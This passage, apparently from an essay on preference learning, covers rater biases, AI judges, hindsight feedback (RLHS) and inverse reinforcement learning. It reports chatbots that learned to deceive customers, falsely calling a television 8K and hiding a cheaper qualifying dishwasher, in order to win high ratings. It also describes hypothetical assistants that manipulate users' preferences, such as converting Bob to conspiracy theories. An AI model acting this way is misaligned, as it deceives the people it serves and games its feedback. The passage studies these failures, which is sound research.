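Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of their own ratings. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and had to explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not point out 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

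This effect, called choice blindness, suggests that many ratings don't express firm preferences. But people's explanations clearly drew on the swapped-in answer in only 21 per cent of the swaps. In another 34.5 per cent, the explanations matched their original choice, so some people may have remembered what they chose without noticing the swap. The swaps also came after people had chosen, so they don't show that the original choices were wrong.

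Wu then randomly reversed some of the labels in a large public set of comparisons and trained reward models on it. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels reduced the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16 to 33 per cent, depending on the model, halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. When Wu reversed half the labels, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, although the reward model's own scores kept rising.

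Reversing some labels at random weakens a preference but doesn't usually overturn it. If a fifth of the labels in the earlier example were reversed at random, the share favouring the familiar future would rise from 27 to 36 per cent, and the unfamiliar future would still win, as it should. Only errors that consistently favour the familiar future, such as a shared forecasting error, could raise that share to 88 per cent. Wu's results therefore show that a reward model can appear to work well when its data are poor, but they don't demonstrate the kind of error that would reverse a ranking of futures.

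### Would AI judges do better?

AI systems already supply some of the comparisons used in training. They have no job or home town to grow attached to, but they learn from what people write, and developers often ask them to predict what people would prefer.

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether such predictions include status quo bias. A chatbot gave 1,648 people classic decision problems, three of which tested status quo bias. In one of the three, an assistant professor chooses between two colleges. Some people read that the professor already worked at one of them, and others read a neutral version. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's demographic details and earlier conversation, and asked the models to answer as that person.

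The table compares the size of the bias among people with its size in GPT-4.1's predictions. Zero means no bias, and the maximum is 3.14. The ranges cover an easy and a demanding conversation before the decision.

| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, told it was a participant | GPT-4.1, told to be highly prone to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a budget | 0.78–0.79 | 0.89–1.50 | 2.78 |
| Choosing an investment | 0.04–0.08 | 0.01–0.15 | 2.76–2.77 |
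| Choosing a college job | 0.46–0.58 | 2.77–2.78 | 2.19–2.63 |

With the plain instruction, GPT-4.1 predicted the bias in the two problems where people showed it and not in the third. But it greatly exaggerated the bias in the job problem, where its predictions of individual choices were only 53 per cent accurate when it had the full conversation. With the same instruction, five of the six other models were worse than GPT-4.1 at predicting where bias would appear across all the decision problems. GPT-5 was right in a third of the conditions, compared with three-quarters for GPT-4.1. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may predict people better, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because even a perfect prediction of biased choices would contain the bias.

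A developer could instead ask an AI judge to predict how satisfied people would be with their lives. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared the predictions of six recent models with the answers of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that richer people would be more satisfied on average, but they exaggerated the difference by about 10 to 31 per cent. People's satisfaction rose by 0.217 points with each step on a ten-step income scale, while the models predicted a rise of 0.239 to 0.284. The models also underestimated the variation in satisfaction among people with similar incomes by 24 to 60 per cent. An AI judge with this fault could predict a society's average satisfaction correctly but underestimate how many people were miserable.

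Errors about other circumstances were less uniform. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* that four older models overstated the harm of unemployment and poor health and understated the importance of feeling free. The models were also less accurate about people in poorer countries with less internet use, which probably contribute less to their training data. A model judge with these faults might underrate society A because its residents have no jobs, as a human rater might. Unemployment in today's societies is also a poor guide to A, where having no job is normal and everyone has a comfortable income.

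AI judges can make errors that people don't. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how winning or losing various sums would feel. When rating one sum at a time, eight of the nine fully trained models gave gains stronger ratings than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment had rated the two about equally. The difference mostly disappeared when two of the models rated many sums together. They asked for the models' own ratings, not predictions about people, but the result suggests that changing a question's format could change the values a developer gets from the same judge.

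Using several AI judges has the same weakness as using many human raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Disagreement between judges can alert a developer to a problem, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction. If every judge has learned from human writing that life without a job is miserable, they may all agree that A is the worse society, and their agreement would add little to one judge's prediction.

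## Asking for judgments after the outcome

If extra raters and AI judges can't correct a shared forecasting error, a developer could instead ask people to judge an outcome after they have lived with it. In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University develop this idea and test an easier version, in which raters see a simulated outcome instead of living through a real one.

They compare two ways of valuing a stretch of time, both based on the sum

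r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is how good one period is for the person, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later periods count for less. Foresight value is what she expects this sum to be, given her own predictions. Hindsight value is the sum for the periods she has already lived through.

Suppose a woman is moving to a new town and expects each of the next two years to be worth 8 points. If γ is 0.9, the foresight value is 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2. The first year turns out to be worth 8, but the second is worth only 4, so the hindsight value is 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 11.6. An AI adviser could raise the foresight value just by making the town sound better than it is, so training on foresight value rewards exaggeration.

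### High ratings for bad purchases

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped customers shop, choose restaurants or pick online courses. In the shopping task, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which products had it. The simulated customer visited two stores, decided what to buy in each and said which store's service it preferred. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each of the two small models they trained as chatbots.

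With immediate feedback, the customer compared the stores right after the conversations. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the product it bought had the feature. With full hindsight, it received all the information about the outcome.

The researchers scored each outcome by its "true utility". Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a product with the feature scored 1, or less if price mattered and the customer had paid more than necessary. They trained the chatbots with PPO, which uses a reward model as standard RLHF does, and with DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons.

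The table gives the results from *RLHS* for the older chatbot, Llama-2-7B. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | PPO: satisfaction | PPO: true utility | DPO: satisfaction | DPO: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, customers' satisfaction rose and their true utility fell. By the end, customers gave the PPO chatbot nearly perfect ratings, but their average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71 per cent of them had bought something without the feature they needed and would have been better off buying nothing.

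In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended one for $1,010 and said it was 8K, although the product information didn't give its resolution. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended the cheapest one listed as 8K, for $1,438.

Hindsight training raised true utility only to about 0.2, but the best possible score was below 1 because in some scenarios no product had the feature. Full hindsight added little to the improvement from partial hindsight.

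With partial hindsight, a chatbot could also mislead customers about products they didn't buy. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it and would have had no complaint afterwards, because partial hindsight covered only the purchased product. People judging their own lives have the same problem. Someone who has lived only in society A can report how life there feels but has to imagine life in society B.

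### The study with human shoppers

The researchers also recruited 200 people, who each shopped with a version of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. People rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements and could keep or return it. Afterward, everyone rated the service again.

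| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. Their satisfaction differed only after they learned what they had bought, which is good evidence that an immediate rating can miss a serious fault.

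The study had 200 participants but only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same group and scenario chose from the same answers. The significance tests treated all 200 people as independent. The results are strong evidence that people reacted differently to these particular answers, but weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do with other products.

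The simulated customer seems to have been a reasonable stand-in for people on this task. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the simulated customer in all ten.

### Why a flawed simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues use simulation because letting people suffer the results of bad advice just to collect their feedback would be slow and sometimes unethical. The published abstract of *RLHS* reports a theoretical result that hindsight still helps even when the outcomes come from the AI system's own model of the world. That model can be wrong, but a simulation doesn't have to be very accurate to stop false claims from being rewarded.

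In an invented example, a television lacks a feature that a customer needs. If a chatbot tells her so, she buys nothing and rates the service 3 out of 5. If it falsely says the television has the feature, she buys it and immediately rates the service 5. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false claim.

Now suppose she sees a simulated outcome before rating the service, and the simulation is right 80 per cent of the time. When it correctly shows that the feature is missing, she rates the service 1. When it is wrong, she still gives a 5. The false claim now averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, less than the 3 for telling the truth. In this example, honesty earns a higher average rating if the simulation is right more than half the time.

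The result depends on the simulation's mistakes being unrelated to the chatbot's claims. If the simulation treated everything the chatbot said as true, the false claim would get a 5 every time.

A simulation of society A could fail in a similar way, because the model behind it, like an AI judge, may have learned people's forecasting errors from their writing. The rater would then see her own error presented as an outcome.

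### Product facts and lived feelings

The shopping task tests whether customers have false beliefs about a product, which hindsight corrects by telling them the facts. It doesn't test whether they can predict how much they will enjoy the product. A television with 8K resolution scored 1 (if price didn't matter) even if its owner would have stopped noticing the sharper picture within a week. The human participants never watched the televisions. The researchers had told them what to look for, so even their second ratings were based on information about an imaginary purchase.

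The restaurant and course tasks are closer to lived experience, because a meal can disappoint someone even if it has everything they asked for. But the people or models rating these outcomes did not eat the meal or take the course themselves.

For the rater comparing societies A and B, a simulated outcome might be a diary of an ordinary Tuesday in her tenth year in A. That would help if she had been thinking only about her first week there. The diary could also mention things the original description left out, such as how often she sees her friends. But she would still have to imagine how the day felt, and she might discount a cheerful diary the way Walsh and Ayton's participants discounted patients' ratings.

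Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, and that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people. Both problems would be much worse when simulating outcomes for a whole society than when simulating outcomes involving a dishwasher.

### Waiting for real outcomes

A developer could avoid simulation by waiting for people to live through the outcome. An early workshop version of *RLHS* emphasised simply delaying people's feedback. The mathematics suggests how long the delay would have to be. If feedback covers N periods after the advice, the estimated difference in value between two AI systems is wrong by at most

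γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible values of a single period. Suppose each period is a year worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The error could be as large as 8.1 points after one year and 3.1 after ten, but only about 0.05 after fifty. These are worst cases, and most outcomes would become clear sooner. But a society can have slow effects, such as the gradual loss of skills that nobody needs for work, and early feedback would miss them.

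The formula also assumes that people know exactly how good each past period was, but after ten years they can report only what they remember.

No company seems to have described a deployed system that trains on users' satisfaction or regret long after the outcome. As far as Liang and colleagues knew, developers trained shopping chatbots such as Amazon's Rufus only on customers' ratings of the conversation. YouTube has explored planning its recommendations over a longer period, partly to avoid clickbait. But recommender systems usually count engagement such as clicks, and someone can keep clicking for months on videos she later regrets watching.

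### When the system changes the judge

*RLHS* treats a person's preferences as fixed. If they can change, the AI system may change what she wants while she waits to judge it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem, which some of them had already studied in recommender systems. They describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health. She would then be content eating fast food and, if asked, would approve of what the assistant had done.

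In another example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. With his original preferences, he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system's score is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, it scores higher by exposing him than by not doing so when there are three or more steps. If only his final preferences count, it scores higher even with one step, because the converted Bob also approves of the first exposure.

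Feedback collected after the outcome is closest to using a person's final preferences. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF already resembles this, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may have flattered or misled them. A longer delay gives an AI system more time to change their preferences.

However, delay can also reveal harm. Clickbait gets a click today but makes people trust the recommendations less, so training a system on a longer period can teach it to avoid clickbait. Lengthening the period can therefore encourage some kinds of influence and discourage others.

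Using the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An AI system scored by that ambition should push him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his old preferences.

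Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a serious weakness in each.

| Preferences that judge the system | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Can reward making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Her original preferences | Can keep her from changing her mind, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
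| Those she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Her preferences at each moment, if the system doesn't affect how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Her preferences at each moment, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait |
| One set the developer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| All the preferences she could come to have, none of which may favour inaction | May allow only inaction |

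These mathematical examples don't show how often real systems change people's preferences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real conversations with AI. Users gave an above-average share of positive ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their value judgments or actions. The share was lower for conversations with signs that such distortion had happened. That fits the idea that hindsight reveals harm that people miss at first. But those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings are partly to be expected from how the researchers selected the conversations.

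Freezing people's preferences at the time of training would also cause problems, even if no AI system influenced those preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values change between generations and with circumstances, so a system that keeps following old preferences will gradually stop serving the people who use it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes allowing a system limited influence on a person's preferences. A developer would compare how those preferences are expected to develop with the system and under a baseline, then cap both the total difference over a period and the largest shift in any one step. These caps would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist overnight, but also an equally fast change that he had good reasons to welcome.

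The limit also depends on the baseline. Suppose a system helps to bring about society A. If its developer uses life in society B as the baseline, every taste that people acquire by growing up in A counts as the system's influence. If the baseline is life in A without that system, almost none of those tastes count.

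## Modelling the bias and removing it from a learned value model

Training on hindsight requires an outcome that someone has lived through or a computer has simulated. A developer who has only forecasts could instead try to correct them mathematically. The developer would model how raters turn the lived value of a future into a rating, estimate how strong their bias is, and calculate backwards from the ratings to the lived values.

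### Running the projection formula backwards

The formula for projection bias, which Loewenstein and colleagues applied to hunger and living standards, can serve as the model. Let u be the lived value of a society, and let p be how much a rater would enjoy living there with her present tastes. Her forecast is

f = (1 − α)u + αp

A developer who knows f, p and α can solve this for the lived value:

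u = (f − αp) / (1 − α)

Suppose residents of society A would rate their lives 7 out of 10, but the rater, with her present tastes, would rate life there only 2 because she would miss her job. If α is 0.4, she forecasts 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. The developer corrects this to (5 − 0.4 × 2) / 0.6 = 7. Society B is much like her own, so her tastes would stay the same there. She correctly forecasts 6, and the correction leaves that score unchanged. The correction therefore moves A from one point behind B to one point ahead.

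The developer has to know α, though. The next table shows A's corrected score for different assumed values of α and compares it with B and C. Society C is another familiar society, with a lived value of 8.

| Assumed α | Corrected score for A | Rank of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 5 | Below B and C |
| 0.2 | 5.75 | Below B and C |
| 0.4 (the true value) | 7 | Above B, below C |
| 0.6 | 9.5 | Above B and C |

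With an assumed α of 0.6, the corrected score is 2.5 points too high, which is worse than the original forecast's error of 2 points. Guessing too low does less harm, since an assumed α of 0.2 leaves the score 1.25 points too low, which is still better than no correction. Guessing too high is worse because the formula divides by 1 − α, which gets smaller as α rises. The division also magnifies unrelated errors in the rater's forecast, so an α of 0.6 turns a half-point error into 1.25 points.

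A developer who has comparisons instead of ratings can build the same formula into the Bradley-Terry model. If 27 of 100 raters choose A over B, an ordinary reward model learns that B is 1 point better, while a model that includes the bias with an α of 0.4 learns that A is 1 point better. Both models predict the raters' choices equally well.

The formula can also be the wrong one. For example, the woman beside the noisy new road expected her annoyance to fall from 5 to 3, but it rose to 6. With an α of 0.4, the developer would adjust her forecast to (3 − 0.4 × 5) / 0.6, or about 1.7, which is further from the actual 6.

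### Inferring what people want from flawed choices

The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what someone wants from what they do. Most early versions assumed that people choose the best option apart from random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pointed out that this assumption fails for someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit, since a program could predict every cigarette the person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

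Evans and colleagues modelled a person who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation. They represented temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k is 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 to her now, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes her mind on day 30.

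Their program then calculated the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the person's choices. In one test, a simulated diner ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, because temptation could explain her visits to the donut shop.

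That is only slightly better than a coin toss, and the probability depended on the program's starting assumptions, rising when they assumed that random slips were less likely. They also showed similar routes through the town to 120 people, who favoured explanations involving temptation too. This suggests that the program explains behaviour somewhat as people do, but not that either is right, since there was no real diner to check the explanations with.

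### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Evans and colleagues chose the biases to include. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a computer can't discover both the biases and the values from data alone, however much it has.

They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. The table applies their argument to a rater who always chooses B over A.

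| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | She picks B regardless of what she wants |
| Perfectly rational | Whatever she picks | She always picks what she wants most |
| Perfectly irrational | The opposite of whatever she picks | She always picks what she wants least |
| Plausible | A good life, which she would have in A | She expects her tastes to stay as they are |
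| Plausible, reversed | A bad life, which she would have in B | She reasons as in the plausible explanation, but aims for the opposite of what she wants |

All five fit her choices. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour to explain.

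Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces it. The first three explanations in the table need only a few more instructions than that program, so they are among the simplest possible. A plausible explanation probably needs many more, because it has to describe her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

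Armstrong and Mindermann argue for that last step without proving it, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. But the reversed explanation alone is a problem. It differs from the plausible one by only two minus signs, so a developer can't use simplicity to tell whether the rater wants a good life or a bad one.

People often agree when they judge each other's biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable. A developer has to build some such assumptions into the system because observation cannot supply them.

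### Information that could settle the question

A developer can estimate α by assuming that a person's later report of how she feels is correct. Suppose a rater is about to take six months off work. She predicts that she will rate her enjoyment at 5, while with her present tastes she would rate it at 2. At the end she reports 7. Rearranging the projection formula gives α = (7 − 5) / (7 − 2) = 0.4. The developer could then use this α to correct her forecast for society A, assuming also that she misjudges a lifetime without a job in the same way as six months without one.

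*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar approach with simulated travellers crossing small grids to reach rewarding squares. The travellers had biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. In one version, a neural network first learned how a traveller behaved on 7,000 grids where it was given the rewards, and then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others. In a second version, the network was given no rewards, but started from the assumption that the traveller was close to rational.

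The researchers then planned the best route according to the inferred rewards and measured the share of the possible reward it collected. Averaged over 12 kinds of traveller, the first version's routes collected 89.5 per cent and the second's 86.4 per cent. Assuming that travellers made only random slips gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming no mistakes gave 67.0 per cent. When the researchers removed the starting assumption from the second version, its routes collected only 2.6 per cent, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

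Shah and colleagues were nevertheless pessimistic, because the neural network was an inaccurate planner. For a traveller who made no mistakes, it collected about 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for an exact method. But the exact method averaged only 72 per cent over all 12 kinds of traveller, so learning the bias was still worthwhile when the developer didn't know the kind of traveller. No people took part, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

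A developer could also estimate α from ratings made in different states, without waiting for anyone to live in A. Suppose the rater judges A once during a good spell at work, when her enjoyment of life in A would be 2, and again when she is exhausted and it would be 6. With an α of 0.4, her two forecasts are 5 and 6.6. The lived value is the same both times, so the 1.6-point difference comes entirely from the 4-point change in her present enjoyment, and the developer can recover α as 1.6 / 4 = 0.4.

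Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, shows that an analyst can't separate projection bias from impatience if people make all their choices in one state, because either could explain the same choices. In Zhang's experiment, 430 people did ten tedious counting tasks in each of two online sessions, two days apart. In the first session, they said how much they would want to be paid to do one extra task, either later that day or at the end of the second session. Some answered after one task, when they were fresh, and others after nine, when they were tired. Everyone would have a rest before the extra task, so their tiredness when answering should not have affected the payment they asked for.

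| Average payment requested | Extra task later that day | Extra task in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh when answering | 34 pence | 34 pence |
| Tired when answering | 44 pence | 38 pence |

Economists might use such answers to estimate a discount factor, which is how much effort in two days counts compared with the same effort today. An analyst who ignored tiredness could divide the fresh group's 34 pence for the later task by the tired group's 44 pence for the earlier one, and get 0.77. The opposite pairing gives about 1.11, which is 44 per cent higher. Zhang describes this difference as an upper bound, because it comes from mixing the groups in the most misleading way. Comparing people in the same state gives about 1.0 for the fresh group and 0.86 for the tired one.

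In the second session, when everyone had experienced both states, fresh and tired people asked for similar amounts. Zhang concludes that the first session's error came mainly from inexperience. A developer who estimated α from inexperienced raters and applied it to experienced ones would therefore overcorrect. Raters judging society A are all inexperienced, but a developer can't compare their answers across states as with tired and fresh raters, because no rater can answer as the person she would be if she had grown up in A.

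*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions in which a person trades one kind of mistake against another, as a doctor does when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. It proves that an observer can recover the exact trade-off even when the person doesn't decide optimally, and that this is easier when the cases are more uncertain. If every patient were obviously ill or obviously well, the doctor's decisions wouldn't show which mistake she minded more. But her trade-off may rest on a bad forecast of how each mistake would feel.

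### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to improve a model of behaviour: adding detail by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or learning the model from data, as Shah and colleagues did. Neither will produce a perfect model of a person, so a developer needs to know how much the remaining errors matter.

Assuming the wrong kind of bias can do more harm than the bias itself. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that instead assumed she was giving in to short-term pleasures might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she could write it again.

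In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that when the inference model included the simulated person's actual bias, that bias sometimes made it harder to infer what the person wanted and sometimes easier. Wrongly treating all the person's mistakes as random made the inference worse by far more than any of these differences.

Small errors in the model are harder to assess. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a model can match a person's behaviour arbitrarily closely and still lead to badly wrong inferred rewards. Their proof relies on a constructed person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

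They then proved a more encouraging result under an extra condition, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition rules out cases where making an option more rewarding first makes a person less likely to choose it and then more likely. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving D halves the bound, so improving the model pays off. Ratings that follow the projection formula plausibly meet the condition, since a higher lived value always raises the forecast. But c would be small if α were close to 1, because the ratings would then contain little information about lived value.

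Hong and colleagues also tried this with real people. Ten people played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers inferred where the landing pad was from how people flew, using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to a close imitation of the players. The more closely the model resembled the players, the more accurate the inference was. But the researchers had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and the values that matter in a whole society are much more complicated.

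Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. If one model scores A at 0.01 and B at −0.01, and another reverses them, the scores are almost identical but the preferences are opposite. They instead measure how differently two sets of rewards rank possible courses of action, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if a system assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, or is slightly wrong about what each action leads to, there is no guarantee that the error will be below 0.5, which they consider very large.

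Rewards that make no difference at one discount factor can outweigh everything else at a slightly different one. Suppose a person gains 900 points on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. If her discount factor is 0.9, the loss counts as 900 when she enters and cancels the gain, so these points don't affect her choices. At 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and she is 10 points worse off. If the amounts were a thousand times larger, she would be 10,000 points worse off.

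Being wrong about how randomly people choose is harmless by the same measure, because it doesn't change which courses of action rank higher. Skalse and Abate also accept that a developer may avoid the problem by restricting which rewards the system considers possible. The projection example has such a restriction, and a small error there has a small effect. If the developer assumes an α of 0.41 instead of 0.4, A's corrected score is about 7.1 instead of 7. A developer who trains a large neural network with few restrictions can't assume that small errors are harmless, though the theorem doesn't show that they usually cause disasters.

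### Learning each customer's bias

A single α for everyone will overcorrect people who forecast well. In *Probe*, Li and Zhao (2023) estimate the bias separately for each person from records of online purchases. For example, a customer wants one video game, and the shop offers her a discounted bundle that includes another. Whether the bundle is worth buying depends on how likely she is to want the second game later.

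Li and Zhao replace the linear projection formula with a power function, because the linear one requires knowing people's true future preferences. If the true probability that a customer will want the second game is q, she acts as if it were q raised to the power α. Unlike in the projection formula, an α of 1 means no bias. If q is 25 per cent, a customer with an α of 0.5 acts as if it were 50 per cent, and one with an α of 2 acts as if it were about 6 per cent. A separate α applies to the probability that she won't want the second game, and each α is the average of one number for the customer and one for the item. The model also allows for customers who judge a price by comparing it with what they expected to pay.

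Li and Zhao report that Probe predicted choices between single items and bundles better than earlier methods. But that doesn't show that the estimated numbers measure projection bias, because the model estimates q from purchase records, and nobody asked customers whether they later wanted the second game. A customer who likes owning complete collections could make the same purchases as one who overestimates how much she will play.

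Li and Zhao also don't use the estimates to correct anyone's choices. They suggest the model could help sellers design better bundles. A seller who knows which customers overestimate their future wants could offer bundles specifically to them.

### When a correction removes a real preference

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, ask whether developers should correct for such effects at all. A correction assumes that people have "true" values hidden behind their biases, and they question whether these values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether a correction might remove valuable information, or whether someone could deliberately use it to discard inconvenient feedback.

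The projection formula can easily remove information. Another rater might correctly predict that life in society A would feel like a 7, but take off 2 points because she objects to depending on the machines' owners. She rates A at 5, the same as the rater with projection bias. If the developer applies the same correction, her score becomes 7, and her objection to dependence disappears from the data.

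The formula can also be abused. In the earlier table, A ranks below both familiar societies when α is 0.2 and above both when it is 0.6. A company that owned the machines in A could argue for 0.6, and hardly anyone could prove it wrong. The company could then claim to be giving people what they really want, even though most had voted against A.

Conitzer and colleagues pose these as open questions and don't propose safeguards, but some are fairly obvious. A developer could ask raters separately how an ordinary day in A would feel and how good a society it is, and correct only the first answer. That would preserve the second rater's objection. However, an α of 0.4 would still raise her accurate forecast of 7 to 10.3, which is off the scale. The developer could also commit to a value of α before seeing the ratings, keep the original ratings, and publish how the ranking changes with other values.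 These measures would make abuse easier to detect, but they wouldn't show which α is right.

Developers could also show raters the corrected score and let them decide whether to accept it. A rater who refuses may be acting on her values or may not believe the correction, just as when a developer tells her that A's residents are happy. In both cases, leaving her rating unchanged avoids overruling her because of a formula.

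A developer who is unsure about α might prefer societies that score well across its whole plausible range. If that range is 0.2 to 0.6, A's corrected score could be anywhere from 5.75 to 9.5, while B's is always 6. A developer who compared the lowest possible scores would choose B, although A's lived value is a point higher. Corrected scores are most uncertain for the societies that differ most from the raters' own, so this caution would bring back some of the bias towards familiar societies that the correction was meant to remove.
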